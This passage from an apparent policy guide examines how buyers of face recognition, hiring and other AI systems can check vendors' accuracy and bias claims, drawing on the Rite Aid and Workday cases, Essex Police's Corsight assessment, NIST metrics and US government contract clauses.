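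The FTC (2023) alleged in its complaint that Rite Aid did not ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy. The vendor's contract made no promises about accuracy and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores but did not measure the rate of false alerts. When it changed vendors, it again obtained no test results before using the software. It never checked, or asked, whether errors varied by race or sex.

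Staff followed customers, told them to leave or called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another store, the software matched a Black woman with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The employees called the police before noticing the mistake.

Rite Aid had no denominator and few records of outcomes, because employees had not entered any result for about two thirds of alerts. The FTC nevertheless found evidence of errors in data that Rite Aid or its vendors already held:

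- Over about eight months, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the watchlist.
- More than 2,000 alerts were for someone whom the system had also "seen" far away at nearly the same time, so that at least one of the sightings was almost certainly wrong.
- One picture from a store in the Bronx produced over 1,000 alerts in roughly two months, more than 99% of them around Los Angeles.

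Anyone with the alert log and a map could have found these errors. The evidence on race and sex is less direct, because the FTC had no error rates by race or sex. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong, however, and alerts were more likely to have low scores in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian, and when the person on the watchlist had a typically feminine name. These patterns suggest a disparity.

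Rite Aid also put most of the cameras in areas where white people were not the largest group. These areas had about 20% of its stores but about 60% of the stores with face recognition, so a store there was about six times as likely to have the cameras as a store elsewhere. Even software with equal error rates would have produced far more false accusations per store in these areas.

Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition (Zahn, 2023, *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*). It disagreed with the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The case shows what the FTC considered careless at the time, but it does not establish what would have been careful enough. In its complaint, the FTC faulted Rite Aid for failing to "test, assess, measure, document, or inquire", so a serious inquiry to the vendor might have counted in Rite Aid's favour. The FTC also listed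 the untested pilot and the lack of later monitoring as separate failures, so a vendor's reassuring answer would probably not have been a complete defence.

### Hospitals and banks

Two American sectors have rules written with purchased tools in mind. The health care rule, 45 CFR 92.210, is part of the Department of Health and Human Services' 2024 regulations against discrimination by organisations that receive federal health funding. It covers "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to AI systems that support clinical decisions. From 1 May 2025, a hospital had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

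What is reasonable for a hospital depends on factors including its size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer told it, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. Relying on the vendor's information is therefore part of compliance, but a hospital that learns a tool uses race must act on that knowledge.

The duty to investigate has a gap because it depends on a tool's inputs, not its results. Suppose a tool predicts how much care patients need from their past spending on care. If Black patients have received less care for the same illness, the tool will underestimate their needs without using race as an input. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still cover such a tool, but a hospital that checked only the list of inputs would miss it.

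Banks received more demanding instructions much earlier, in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another banking supervisor, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models, such as those that predict whether borrowers will repay. The agencies told banks to apply the same principles to vendors' models as to their own. Under the guidance, a bank should get evidence from the vendor about the model's design and intended use, and test results showing that it works. The bank should then validate its own use of the model and keep comparing the predictions with what happened to its customers.

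The supervisors expected that vendors would often keep the code and other details secret, so they told banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output moves) and benchmarking (comparing the results with another model's). Both are forms of output testing, and the approach resembles the more lenient reading of *Bridges*, which accepts thorough outside testing in place of the training data. A bank has an advantage, though, because it eventually finds out who repaid, at least among those it lent to, while an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done the job.

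### *Mobley v. Workday*

Each of these rules gives the deployer some way to show that it took care, but American employment law is harder on deployers. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute, an employer can be liable for disparate impact, meaning a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex, even if the employer never meant it to. A vendor's assurance that its tool is fair is not a defence. The employer has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and it still loses if it refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have served it equally well.

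*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the vendor is also liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday in 2023, but not the employers.

Workday argued that it only supplies software. In July 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not alleged that it finds workers for employers. But the federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and she held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to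 it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this.

At the hearing, Lin put a hypothetical to Workday in which a vendor sells employers a tool that, without their knowledge, screens out everyone who went to a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would fail unless the employer knew. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. An employer's ignorance can thus protect it from a claim of intentional discrimination, but not from a claim of disparate impact.

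Lin also wrote that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring. If Mobley wins, vendors will bear the risk alongside their customers. Lin ruled only that his allegations, if true, would be enough to support his claim.

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed people over forty to join the age claim as a group. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, that July she included applicants scored or ranked by HiredScore, a product that Workday had acquired. In June 2026 she ruled on the claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday would be directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers were liable.

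On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify nationwide classes. Its arguments, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, show how difficult these claims are to prove:

- Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer switches them on and configures them.
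- Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately to see whether the employer had delegated anything.
- There is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the plaintiffs obtained do not include it.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

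The last argument is weaker than it looks, because most applications end in rejection or silence everywhere. The comparison shows little without the rates at which each kind of employer rejected older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. The point about missing ages is more serious, because nobody can calculate a disparity without them.

If Workday is right that recruiters make the real decisions, it may avoid liability, but the employers will look more responsible for any discrimination. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

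### The American states

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems every year. The state repealed the Act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. The replacement removes the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

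Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, focuses on informing consumers about automated tools that materially influence important decisions about them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must document a tool's intended uses, notify people before a decision, and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). In some cases people can have a human reconsider the decision. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. Enforcement is uncertain because the AI company xAI has challenged Colorado's legislation in court, and LawFuel reported a stay on enforcement until after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

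A duty to explain may still expose some errors, because a rejected applicant who learns that the tool misread her work history can ask the company to correct it. But no single explanation can reveal that a tool rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones, so the Colorado law leaves disparities to ordinary discrimination law.

California employment regulations in force since 1 October 2025 do not require an employer to test for bias, but when someone sues, a court may consider how good, recent and broad any tests were, what they found, and what the employer did about it. An employer that ignores a bad result may be worse off than one whose test was clean. The regulations also treat a company that performs an employer's traditional functions, including with automated tools, as the employer's agent. Employers must keep the data from these tools for four years, so an employer whose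 vendor stores the data needs a contract that lets it comply.

According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. The law probably changes little in principle, since blaming the software was not a recognised defence to disparate impact before. Other jurisdictions do require testing. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of hiring tools.

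### Federal policy on disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them the lowest priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints against employers, told its staff to close charges based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed the parts of its regulations that barred organisations it funds from practices with discriminatory effects.

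An executive order can't change a statute, though. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue on their own. HR Dive reported that Judge Lin has also held that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. For American employers, the risk has moved from federal investigators to private lawsuits and the states. In those suits, the lack of training data hampers applicants at least as much as the employer, and an employer that has kept records by group may be the only party able to show what its tool did.

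| Rule | Who must check | What counts as checking | What excuses the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027) | Vendor tests; deployer monitors | Following the instructions, suitable input data, acting on signs of risk | Having followed the instructions, with no reason to suspect a risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (same date) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, credit scorers, life and health insurers | Written assessment before first use | A similar earlier assessment, if still accurate |
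| Dutch equality law | Deployer, once the facts suggest discrimination | Evidence from its own use, such as logs | Proof that the system did not discriminate, or a good justification if it did |
| US consumer law (Rite Aid, settled 2023) | Deployer | Asking for test results, testing in the pilot, tracking false alerts | Unsettled; a vendor's disclaimer did not help |
| US health care, 45 CFR 92.210 | Deployer | Finding tools that use race, sex, age and similar inputs, and reducing the risk | Reasonable efforts |
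| US bank guidance of 2011 | Deployer | Vendor's evidence, own validation, comparison with outcomes | Secret code justifies different tests, not fewer |
| Title VII (*Mobley* pending on vendors) | No duty to test, but the employer is liable for effects | Testing can reveal a problem early | Business necessity, with no less discriminatory alternative |
| California employment rules | No duty to test | Quality, recency and results of tests, and the response | Good testing helps the defence |
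| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Nobody has to test for bias | Documents, notices and explanations | Ordinary discrimination law still applies |

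## Checking the vendor's evidence before buying

A buyer's enquiries usually start with the papers that the vendor sends. Each paper may be accurate about something, but that something is often not quite the system on offer. The buyer can put four questions to every result, in this order:

1. Did anyone test this product, in this version?
2. Did the tester use the threshold that the buyer will use?
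3. Were the people and conditions like the buyer's own?
4. Who ran the test, and has the tester published the result?

| Document | What it can establish | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | Error rates for one version, at certain thresholds, on the people who took part | Rates for another version or crowd, or for groups with few participants |
| Benchmark listing | How an algorithm compares with others on the same pictures | Whether the product on sale contains that algorithm, or how it performs with the buyer's cameras |
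| Model card or system card | What the developer intends the system for, and which weaknesses it admits | Weaknesses the developer did not look for, or changes a reseller made |
| Certificate | That an organisation met a named standard on a certain date | Error rates, unless the standard sets them |
| Impact assessment | What an organisation considered, and when | Whether the system is accurate or fair |

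A model card is a developer's summary of what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. A system card does the same for a whole system. The weaknesses a developer admits are probably the most reliable part, since it has little reason to invent them. If a vendor builds an assistant on another company's model, the card usually describes the underlying model without the instructions, filters and documents the vendor added, so the deployer still needs to test the vendor's product.

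### A threshold from another company's software

When Essex Police bought Corsight's software in 2024, it had the vendor's two American test results as evidence. In its first equality assessment, the force promised to set the threshold "at 0.6 or above", saying that false positives were equitable across all demographic groups at that level. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* traced the figure to the National Physical Laboratory's tests of NEC's software, which Essex does not use. The article was based on documents that Big Brother Watch obtained under freedom of information rules.

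A threshold has no fixed meaning outside the software it belongs to. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that some developers score from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and that a threshold often changes its meaning between versions of one product. The scores are not probabilities, so 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of a match. The force's street setting of 55, which Jennings also writes as 0.55, is below the level that its first assessment had called fair.

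Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School, told Computer Weekly that the assessment was "clearly inadequate" and the product of cutting and pasting. The force replied that it took its equality duty very seriously and that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing. It said it had scanned 1.7 million faces in over 50 deployments with one false alert, caused by the thumbnail picture, and was arranging further tests with Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory. It did not explain why it had relied on tests of different software.

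A record of only one false alert is good evidence that false alerts are rare, and better evidence than anything the vendor supplied. But the force gathered it after buying the system, and a single error is too few to compare error rates between groups. The contract does not solve this, because under *Bridges* a force cannot delegate its enquiries to a supplier.

The force's own trial is hard to assess. The force told Big Brother Watch that, as of 16 January 2025, it had done no "formal or detailed" testing. Yet Jennings treats the absence of false alerts in the July 2024 trial as a sign that the software was safe, without reporting how many officers took part or how often they walked past the camera. If 300 people pass a camera without a false alert, the true false-alert rate could still be as high as 1%.

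### The figure that NIST did not publish

The first assessment also relied on a claim about NIST, the US standards agency, which tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit. The force wrote that Corsight's algorithm had a "bias differential" of 0.0006 in its false match rate, the lowest of any that NIST had tested, "according to the supplier". The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people in which the software finds a match. Computer Weekly searched NIST's public results and found nothing to support the figure or the ranking.

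NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page compares algorithms for bias across 50 groups of people, defined by region of birth, age and sex. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 0.00003. It then divides the worst group's rate by the best group's and by two kinds of average across all the groups, and also reports two measures of spread. The page does not report the difference between two groups' rates or rank algorithms by it.

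In July 2022 Corsight announced that it had "ranked top" in NIST's test for reducing bias, in a press release that appears in SecurityInfoWatch's *Corsight AI facial recognition tech ranks top in NIST bias testing* (2022), but it did not come first on NIST's ratios. That month, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, its worst group had a false match rate 20.63 times the geometric mean, which a single very high rate distorts less than it does an ordinary average. Results across the field ran from just over 6 to more than 300. Computer Weekly later found that Corsight's worst group had 113 times the rate of its best, which put it 22nd. The leading algorithm, from Idemia, had a ratio of 5. Corsight had, however, improved on its two previous submissions.

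The 0.0006 figure may still have come from real NIST data. In the February 2026 assessment, Jennings derives it from separate rates for Black and white men and women. NIST's reports on one-to-one comparison, such as NIST (2019), chart accuracy on police mugshots for the same four groups. The supplier could have read the rates off such a chart and subtracted them itself, which would explain why critics who looked at the bias rankings did not find the figure there. A buyer could settle this by asking for the page number.

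Corsight told Computer Weekly that the publication's report was "partial, manipulated and misleading" and that tests by NIST and others had proved Corsight's algorithms the least biased in the industry. The company did not identify any error or explain where the 0.0006 came from. The February 2026 assessment still ranks the algorithm first.

### Why 0.0006 is not small

These are the false match rates that Jennings gives, with the results they would produce in a search of 2,000 people, the average size of an Essex watchlist:

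| Group | False match rate, one comparison | Average wrong matches per passer-by | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.0005 | 1.0 | 63% |
| Black men | 0.0007 | 1.4 | 75% |
| White men | 0.0010 | 2.0 | 86% |
| Black women | 0.0011 | 2.2 | 89% |

Jennings subtracts the lowest rate from the highest and describes the difference as "just 6 in 10,000 comparisons". But dividing the highest by the lowest shows that the software was 2.2 times as likely to confuse two Black women as two white women. Corsight's press release had claimed that the rates for Black and white subjects were "identical".

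The difference between two groups' error rates is always small when errors are rare, even if one rate is many times the other. Suppose another algorithm wrongly matched white women once in 100,000 comparisons and Black women 50 times. The difference would be 0.00049, so the algorithm would beat Corsight on the force's measure, although it was 50 times as likely to confuse two Black women as two white women. Ratios can also mislead, because a rate close to zero for one group produces a huge ratio even if the software is very accurate for everybody. The buyer therefore needs each group's error rate, and preferably the counts behind it.

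The ratios of 2.2 and 113 may both be correct for the same algorithm. NIST's rankings use a much stricter threshold and count older West African women, for whom Corsight's rate was highest, separately. Results for four broad groups hide differences between young and old, and these four leave out people of Asian descent, for whom NIST generally finds more false positives. A force needs results for the groups that live in its area.

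### From one comparison to a watchlist

The rates Jennings quotes are for one-to-one comparison, as at a passport gate, where the software compares a traveller with a single photograph. On the street, the software compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist, so every person added to the list is another chance to make a mistake.

If the software makes *n* separate comparisons, each with a probability *f* of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *n* × *f* is small, this is close to *n* × *f*, so false alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist. NIST (2022) uses the same formula, with a different *f* for each pairing of groups. The last column of the table uses it too, assuming for simplicity that everyone on the watchlist belongs to the passer-by's own group.

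At those rates, the cameras would have raised false alerts for most of the innocent people in the street. But the force had only four false alerts, very roughly one in every 1.3 billion comparisons, compared with one in 1,000 for white men in the test. The force must be running the software at a much stricter setting than the one used for the vendor's figures. The vendor's evidence does not show whether the gap between Black and white women is wider or narrower at that setting.

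Patrick Grother, a NIST scientist, told Computer Weekly that some developers do not build a search out of separate one-to-one comparisons. Some adjust each score in light of the rest of the watchlist, and others use an index that skips most of the comparisons, which can keep the false alert rate flat as the list grows. NIST therefore advises people to test searches separately, and its own search tests break down false positives by sex and region of birth. In its examples, one algorithm's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times its rate for European women, while another's rate for every group was within three times its rate for European women.

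Even a search test's results depend on who is in the database. In a hypothetical NIST example, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software is 100 times as likely to confuse two women as two men. Searches for people who are not in the database return a wrong match one time in five for women and fewer than one time in 100 for men. NIST suggests running the operational system offline on large batches of pictures and setting the threshold for the group with the most false positives.

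### Laboratory results and street conditions

The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024) points out that NIST's tests measure laboratory performance and are voluntary. A company therefore decides whether and when to submit an algorithm. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes the tested algorithms as prototypes from companies' research laboratories. NIST tested "Corsight_003" in 2022, and Corsight had submitted nothing newer by May 2025. The National Physical Laboratory later tested the product Apollo 4 for Essex, and Jennings does not say whether it contains the same algorithm. A buyer should get the vendor to confirm in writing whether the product contains the algorithm that NIST tested.

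Testing on laboratory photographs is less of a problem for measuring false matches than for measuring missed ones. In response to critics of its tidy portraits, NIST says that false match rates differ widely between groups even in good photographs, because developers did not train their algorithms on diverse data or to equalise the rates. Poor photographs mainly increase the number of people the software misses. A buyer can therefore use a NIST listing to compare algorithms on false matches, but can learn little from it about how many wanted people a camera on a dark street will catch.

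The other American result came from a 2022 Department of Homeland Security test of face recognition with various cameras. Jennings reports that Corsight correctly identified 99.8% of people overall and over 99.3% in every skin tone group, and concludes that it can "perform equally across all demographics". But the test covered only correct identifications, as Big Brother Watch's Jake Hurfurt pointed out. It could not show whether the software wrongly flags people in one group more often than in another, and a wrong flag is more likely than a missed match to get an innocent person stopped.

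The 99.8% is also a "matching" rate, which normally leaves out people whose faces the camera failed to capture. According to Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real world conditions*, most errors at that event arose in capturing the image. IPVM, which tests surveillance equipment, found that products from eight camera and software makers often fell short of claims of 99% accuracy or better. In later trials on British streets, Corsight's system correctly identified 89% and 51% of people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

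The department objected to how Corsight advertised the result. When the company claimed to be "#1 in overall recognition" and first for several groups, officials responded that they did not know what the claim referred to and that participants had to clear such claims with them beforehand. Several other manufacturers had achieved similar results. The department published the results under aliases, and Corsight's was "Tioga", so a buyer would need to ask for the alias to look up the score.

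### Certificates

Corsight obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in March 2025, more than seven months after Essex finished procurement. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company must show an auditor that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. The standard sets no maximum error rate and does not require equal error rates across groups, so two vendors could hold the same certificate even if one's software made ten times as many errors as the other's.

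The standard applies to an organisation's management, not to software, although Jennings writes that "the Corsight software" achieved the accreditation. The certificate is still useful, because a certified vendor should have risk assessments and test records that a buyer can ask to see. The buyer should also read the certificate's scope, which may cover only part of the company.

He adds that the algorithm "passed" ISO/IEC 19795-1 in 2025. That standard sets out how to test a biometric system and report the results. The National Physical Laboratory followed it, which is a reason to trust its measurements, but a laboratory can follow the standard and still find that the software works badly.

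### Borrowed impact assessments

A buyer may also receive an impact assessment from another customer. Kent Police plans to adopt the Essex system, and Kent's assessment repeats the NIST and Homeland Security passages almost word for word. Jennings is jointly responsible for that assessment as authorising officer for both forces. Kent also intends to rely on the trial that Essex ran in July 2024.

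Sharing test results makes sense when two forces use the same software at the same settings. But Kent's text, dated June 2026, gives 52 deployments and describes the false alert of October 2024 as the only one, while Essex had reported 76 deployments and four false alerts four months earlier. Kent also lists the National Physical Laboratory's work as "ongoing", although Essex had published it in March. The document looks like a draft, since many of Kent's own consultations are still to be arranged, and the force has time to correct it. Anyone who copies an assessment should at least check the date of every figure and go back to the original test report.

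### Vendors that regulators caught

In December 2024 the FTC took action against IntelliVision, a Californian company whose face recognition software is used in home security systems. IntelliVision had advertised software with "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for the first claim and that the second was false or misleading. The company had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it used pictures of about 100,000 people and variants of those pictures.

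NIST's published results undermined IntelliVision's claims, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, so a careful buyer could have doubted them. An ordinary buyer could not check the number of faces in the training data, because only the company could see that data. A vendor's statements about its training data therefore deserve less weight than its test results, even when they sound more precise.

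Under the proposed settlement, IntelliVision may not make claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing to support them. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote separately that a reasonable consumer could take "zero bias" to mean equal rates of false positives and false negatives, and that the company had to substantiate every reasonable reading of its words. A buyer can likewise ask a vendor that advertises "no bias" which error rates it means, for which groups and at what threshold.

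In a similar case in health care, the Texas attorney general settled in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the AI made up. The attorney general considered the figure probably inaccurate. The company denied breaking the law but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such figures. To judge that figure, a hospital would have needed to know what counted as severe, who looked for the errors, and whether the 100,000 were summaries, sentences or words.

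Both settlements mainly restrict what the companies may claim in future. They did not make the software customers had already bought more accurate.

### When to stop a purchase

Many gaps in a vendor's papers are repairable. If the only test is of an older version, the buyer can pay for a new one. A purchase should stop, at least until the vendor resolves the problem, in these cases:

- The vendor will not identify the version it had tested, or confirm that the product on sale contains it.
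- The tester's own publication does not contain the claimed result, and the vendor cannot say where it comes from.
- The vendor gives a ranking, an average or a difference between groups, but refuses to give the rates for each group.
- The product searches a list, and the vendor has only one-to-one results and will not allow a search test.
- The recommended threshold comes from another product, or the vendor cannot say what error rates to expect at that threshold.
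- The vendor refuses to let anyone independent test the system.

By this list, Essex should have questioned the 0.6 threshold and the NIST ranking in 2024. It might still have bought the software, since its record of false alerts has been good, but it would have had to commission a proper test before its first deployment instead of after about 50. If a vendor refuses to allow independent testing, a buyer cannot make up for it by reading the evidence more carefully. The refusal probably rules the vendor out for a British public body, and any other buyer should find out about it before signing, while it can still choose another vendor.

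## Writing the right to test into the contract

A buyer that wants to test a vendor's system usually needs the vendor's help, and the law rarely forces the vendor to give it. Section 149 obliges a British police force to make enquiries about its software but doesn't require the software company to answer. In the EU, vendors of hiring and policing systems do not have to give buyers the Article 13 instructions until December 2027. Until then, and often afterwards, a deployer has only the rights in its contract. Its best chance of getting those rights is before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale.

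Governments have drafted some of the most detailed terms of this kind. In the United States, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-22, tells federal agencies what to put in their contracts for most kinds of AI. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has since written a clause for large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026.

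In 2025, experts revised the EU's model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI to fit the AI Act, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The full version turns the vendor's duties under the Act, including the duty to examine training data for bias, into contractual promises to the buyer. It also lets the buyer audit the vendor. A public body that signs it now can hold the vendor to these duties before the Act's postponed requirements apply. But the parties must still negotiate acceptance, payment and liability, and those terms determine what happens when a system does badly in a test.

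### A trial before acceptance

At acceptance, the buyer agrees that the vendor has delivered what it promised, and usually has to pay. A buyer that tests the system before then can decline it if the result is bad, while one that tests afterwards has to argue about a refund. The contract also has to specify what the test will measure and what counts as a pass. Rite Aid ran a pilot but never measured false alerts, so no result could have stopped the purchase.

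Under M-25-22, agencies must test the systems on offer before they choose one, "to the greatest extent practicable". For tests during the contract, they must use data that the agency has defined. Under the memo, these data should resemble what the system will process in use, and the vendor should not have access to them. A vendor that has seen the test cases can adjust the system to pass them.

Keeping the test cases secret is difficult when the product runs on the vendor's computers, because the vendor receives every case the buyer submits. The contract can forbid the vendor from keeping those cases or training on them, and the buyer can use new ones for each test. M-25-22 already requires contracts to bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent.

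### Permission to test and to publish

A customer with access to a system does not necessarily have permission to test it. A licence may cap the number of queries or forbid automated use. Some software licences ban customers from publishing benchmark results. Database vendors have used such bans for decades, and they are known as DeWitt clauses, after an academic whose published tests Oracle objected to.

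M-25-22 requires vendors to provide "the access and time necessary for agencies to complete independent evaluation", and suggests quarterly or twice-yearly checks. The GSA clause is more specific about testing. It lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the system as configured for its users, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools, according to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. A vendor's demonstration version may have different filters or instructions, so its results may not carry over to the buyer's system. The assessments can cover "bias, truthfulness, safety", unsolicited ideological content and anything else the government chooses, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

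The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Without this provision, an agency could negotiate a right to test and then lose it when an employee clicks "I agree".

American agencies have less protection when they want to publish. M-25-22 only bars contract terms that stop an agency from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests and what it finds. Internal disclosure would not inform the people the system affects or the next buyer. A better contract term would let the buyer publish error rates for each group, along with the version and settings tested. The vendor could have two weeks to point out mistakes, but no veto.

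### Scores, logs and records

A buyer needs the scores as well as the alerts to compare thresholds, so the contract should require the vendor to supply at least the score, threshold, time and software version for each result. It should also let the buyer link these records to the age, sex or ethnicity of the people concerned, where the law allows. The plaintiffs in the Workday case had no such data on age.

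For agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps, a score is not enough. The GSA clause requires the contractor to summarize the intermediate actions the system recorded, the sources it retrieved and the models that handled the request. According to the clause, this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A buyer can use it to establish that an assistant opened a file and emailed it to someone, but perhaps not why.

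Another GSA term requires the vendor to delete the government's data when the contract ends, including copies and any model weights fine-tuned on the data, and to document the deletion. This protects privacy, but it could also destroy the buyer's evidence of how the system treated people. California employers must keep such data for four years, so they need the right to export their records before the vendor deletes them.

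### When the model changes

A test result applies to one version of a system. Under the GSA clause, a contractor that plans to replace a model must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days after a major change and 15 after a minor one. The contractor must also report, within seven days of identifying it, any material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate. Zava points out that this does not give the agency advance warning. If the contractor takes two months to notice a problem, the agency may not hear about it until the third. GSA's June draft had asked for 30 days' notice before a planned material change, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

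Fifteen days may be enough to rerun a few thousand saved questions through a chatbot, but it is far too short to recruit 400 volunteers to walk past police cameras. A police force should keep the footage from its first trial, with the volunteers' consent, so that it can run the same faces through each new version. M-25-22 also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet agreed standards before it goes live, and that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails to meet them.

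A vendor that builds on another company's model may not be able to promise any of this. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its Claude models, and a contractor using that model could not keep it running for a customer who wanted longer. Under the GSA clause, if another company retires the model, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor. The buyer should ask which company developed the model and how much notice it gives before retiring one.

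### Error limits that a test can settle

A deployer cannot enforce a promise of "industry-leading accuracy". A usable limit specifies the type of error, the groups it covers, the settings and the test. For example, a vendor might promise that, at a threshold of 55 and with 2,000 people on the watchlist, the software will wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of innocent passers-by in any listed group.

The parties also have to agree on the size of the test. If 3,000 innocent people from one group pass the camera without a false alert, the buyer can be about 95% confident that the group's false-alert rate is below 0.1%. But if the true rate is 0.05%, half the rate the vendor promised, the software would average 1.5 false alerts in 3,000 passes, and a rule that allows none would reject it about 78% of the time. The parties can reduce this risk with a larger test that allows a few errors, or with a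 looser limit.

Vought encourages agencies to link payment to performance but tells them to check that they have chosen the right measures. A bonus for overall accuracy could make a disparity worse, since the easiest way to earn it may be to improve results for the largest group.

### Stopping, and paying for harm

A deployer that finds a problem may need to switch the system off the same day. If it must keep paying the monthly fee, or has committed to a minimum number of uses, it has a reason to wait. The contract should therefore let it suspend use without penalty and without first proving a fault. GSA's June draft let agencies suspend a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which invites disputes about whether an issue exists. The final text lets them suspend it "at any time".

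Ending the contract usually takes longer than a suspension. The June draft required written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In the final clause, a contractor at fault pays decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

Vendors may show a regulator what they will not show a customer. A contract can require the vendor to answer a regulator's questions directly and in confidence, including questions about training data. Such a clause is most useful where the regulator has no legal power over the vendor, for example because the company is abroad.

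The vendor can promise to reimburse the deployer for claims over harm to the public, which lawyers call an indemnity. Rite Aid's first vendor gave it a disclaimer instead. An indemnity does not free an employer from liability to rejected applicants or a police force from its equality duty, and it is worth only what the vendor can afford to pay. A contract could reasonably make the vendor pay when errors exceed the agreed limits, and the deployer pay when the cause was its own threshold, poor pictures or staff. Without logs, neither side could show which of these caused the harm.

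### What agencies need not ask for

In December 2025 the budget office issued a second memorandum, M-26-04, on language models. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from a vendor:

- the policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card
- guides for users
- a way to report outputs that break the principles

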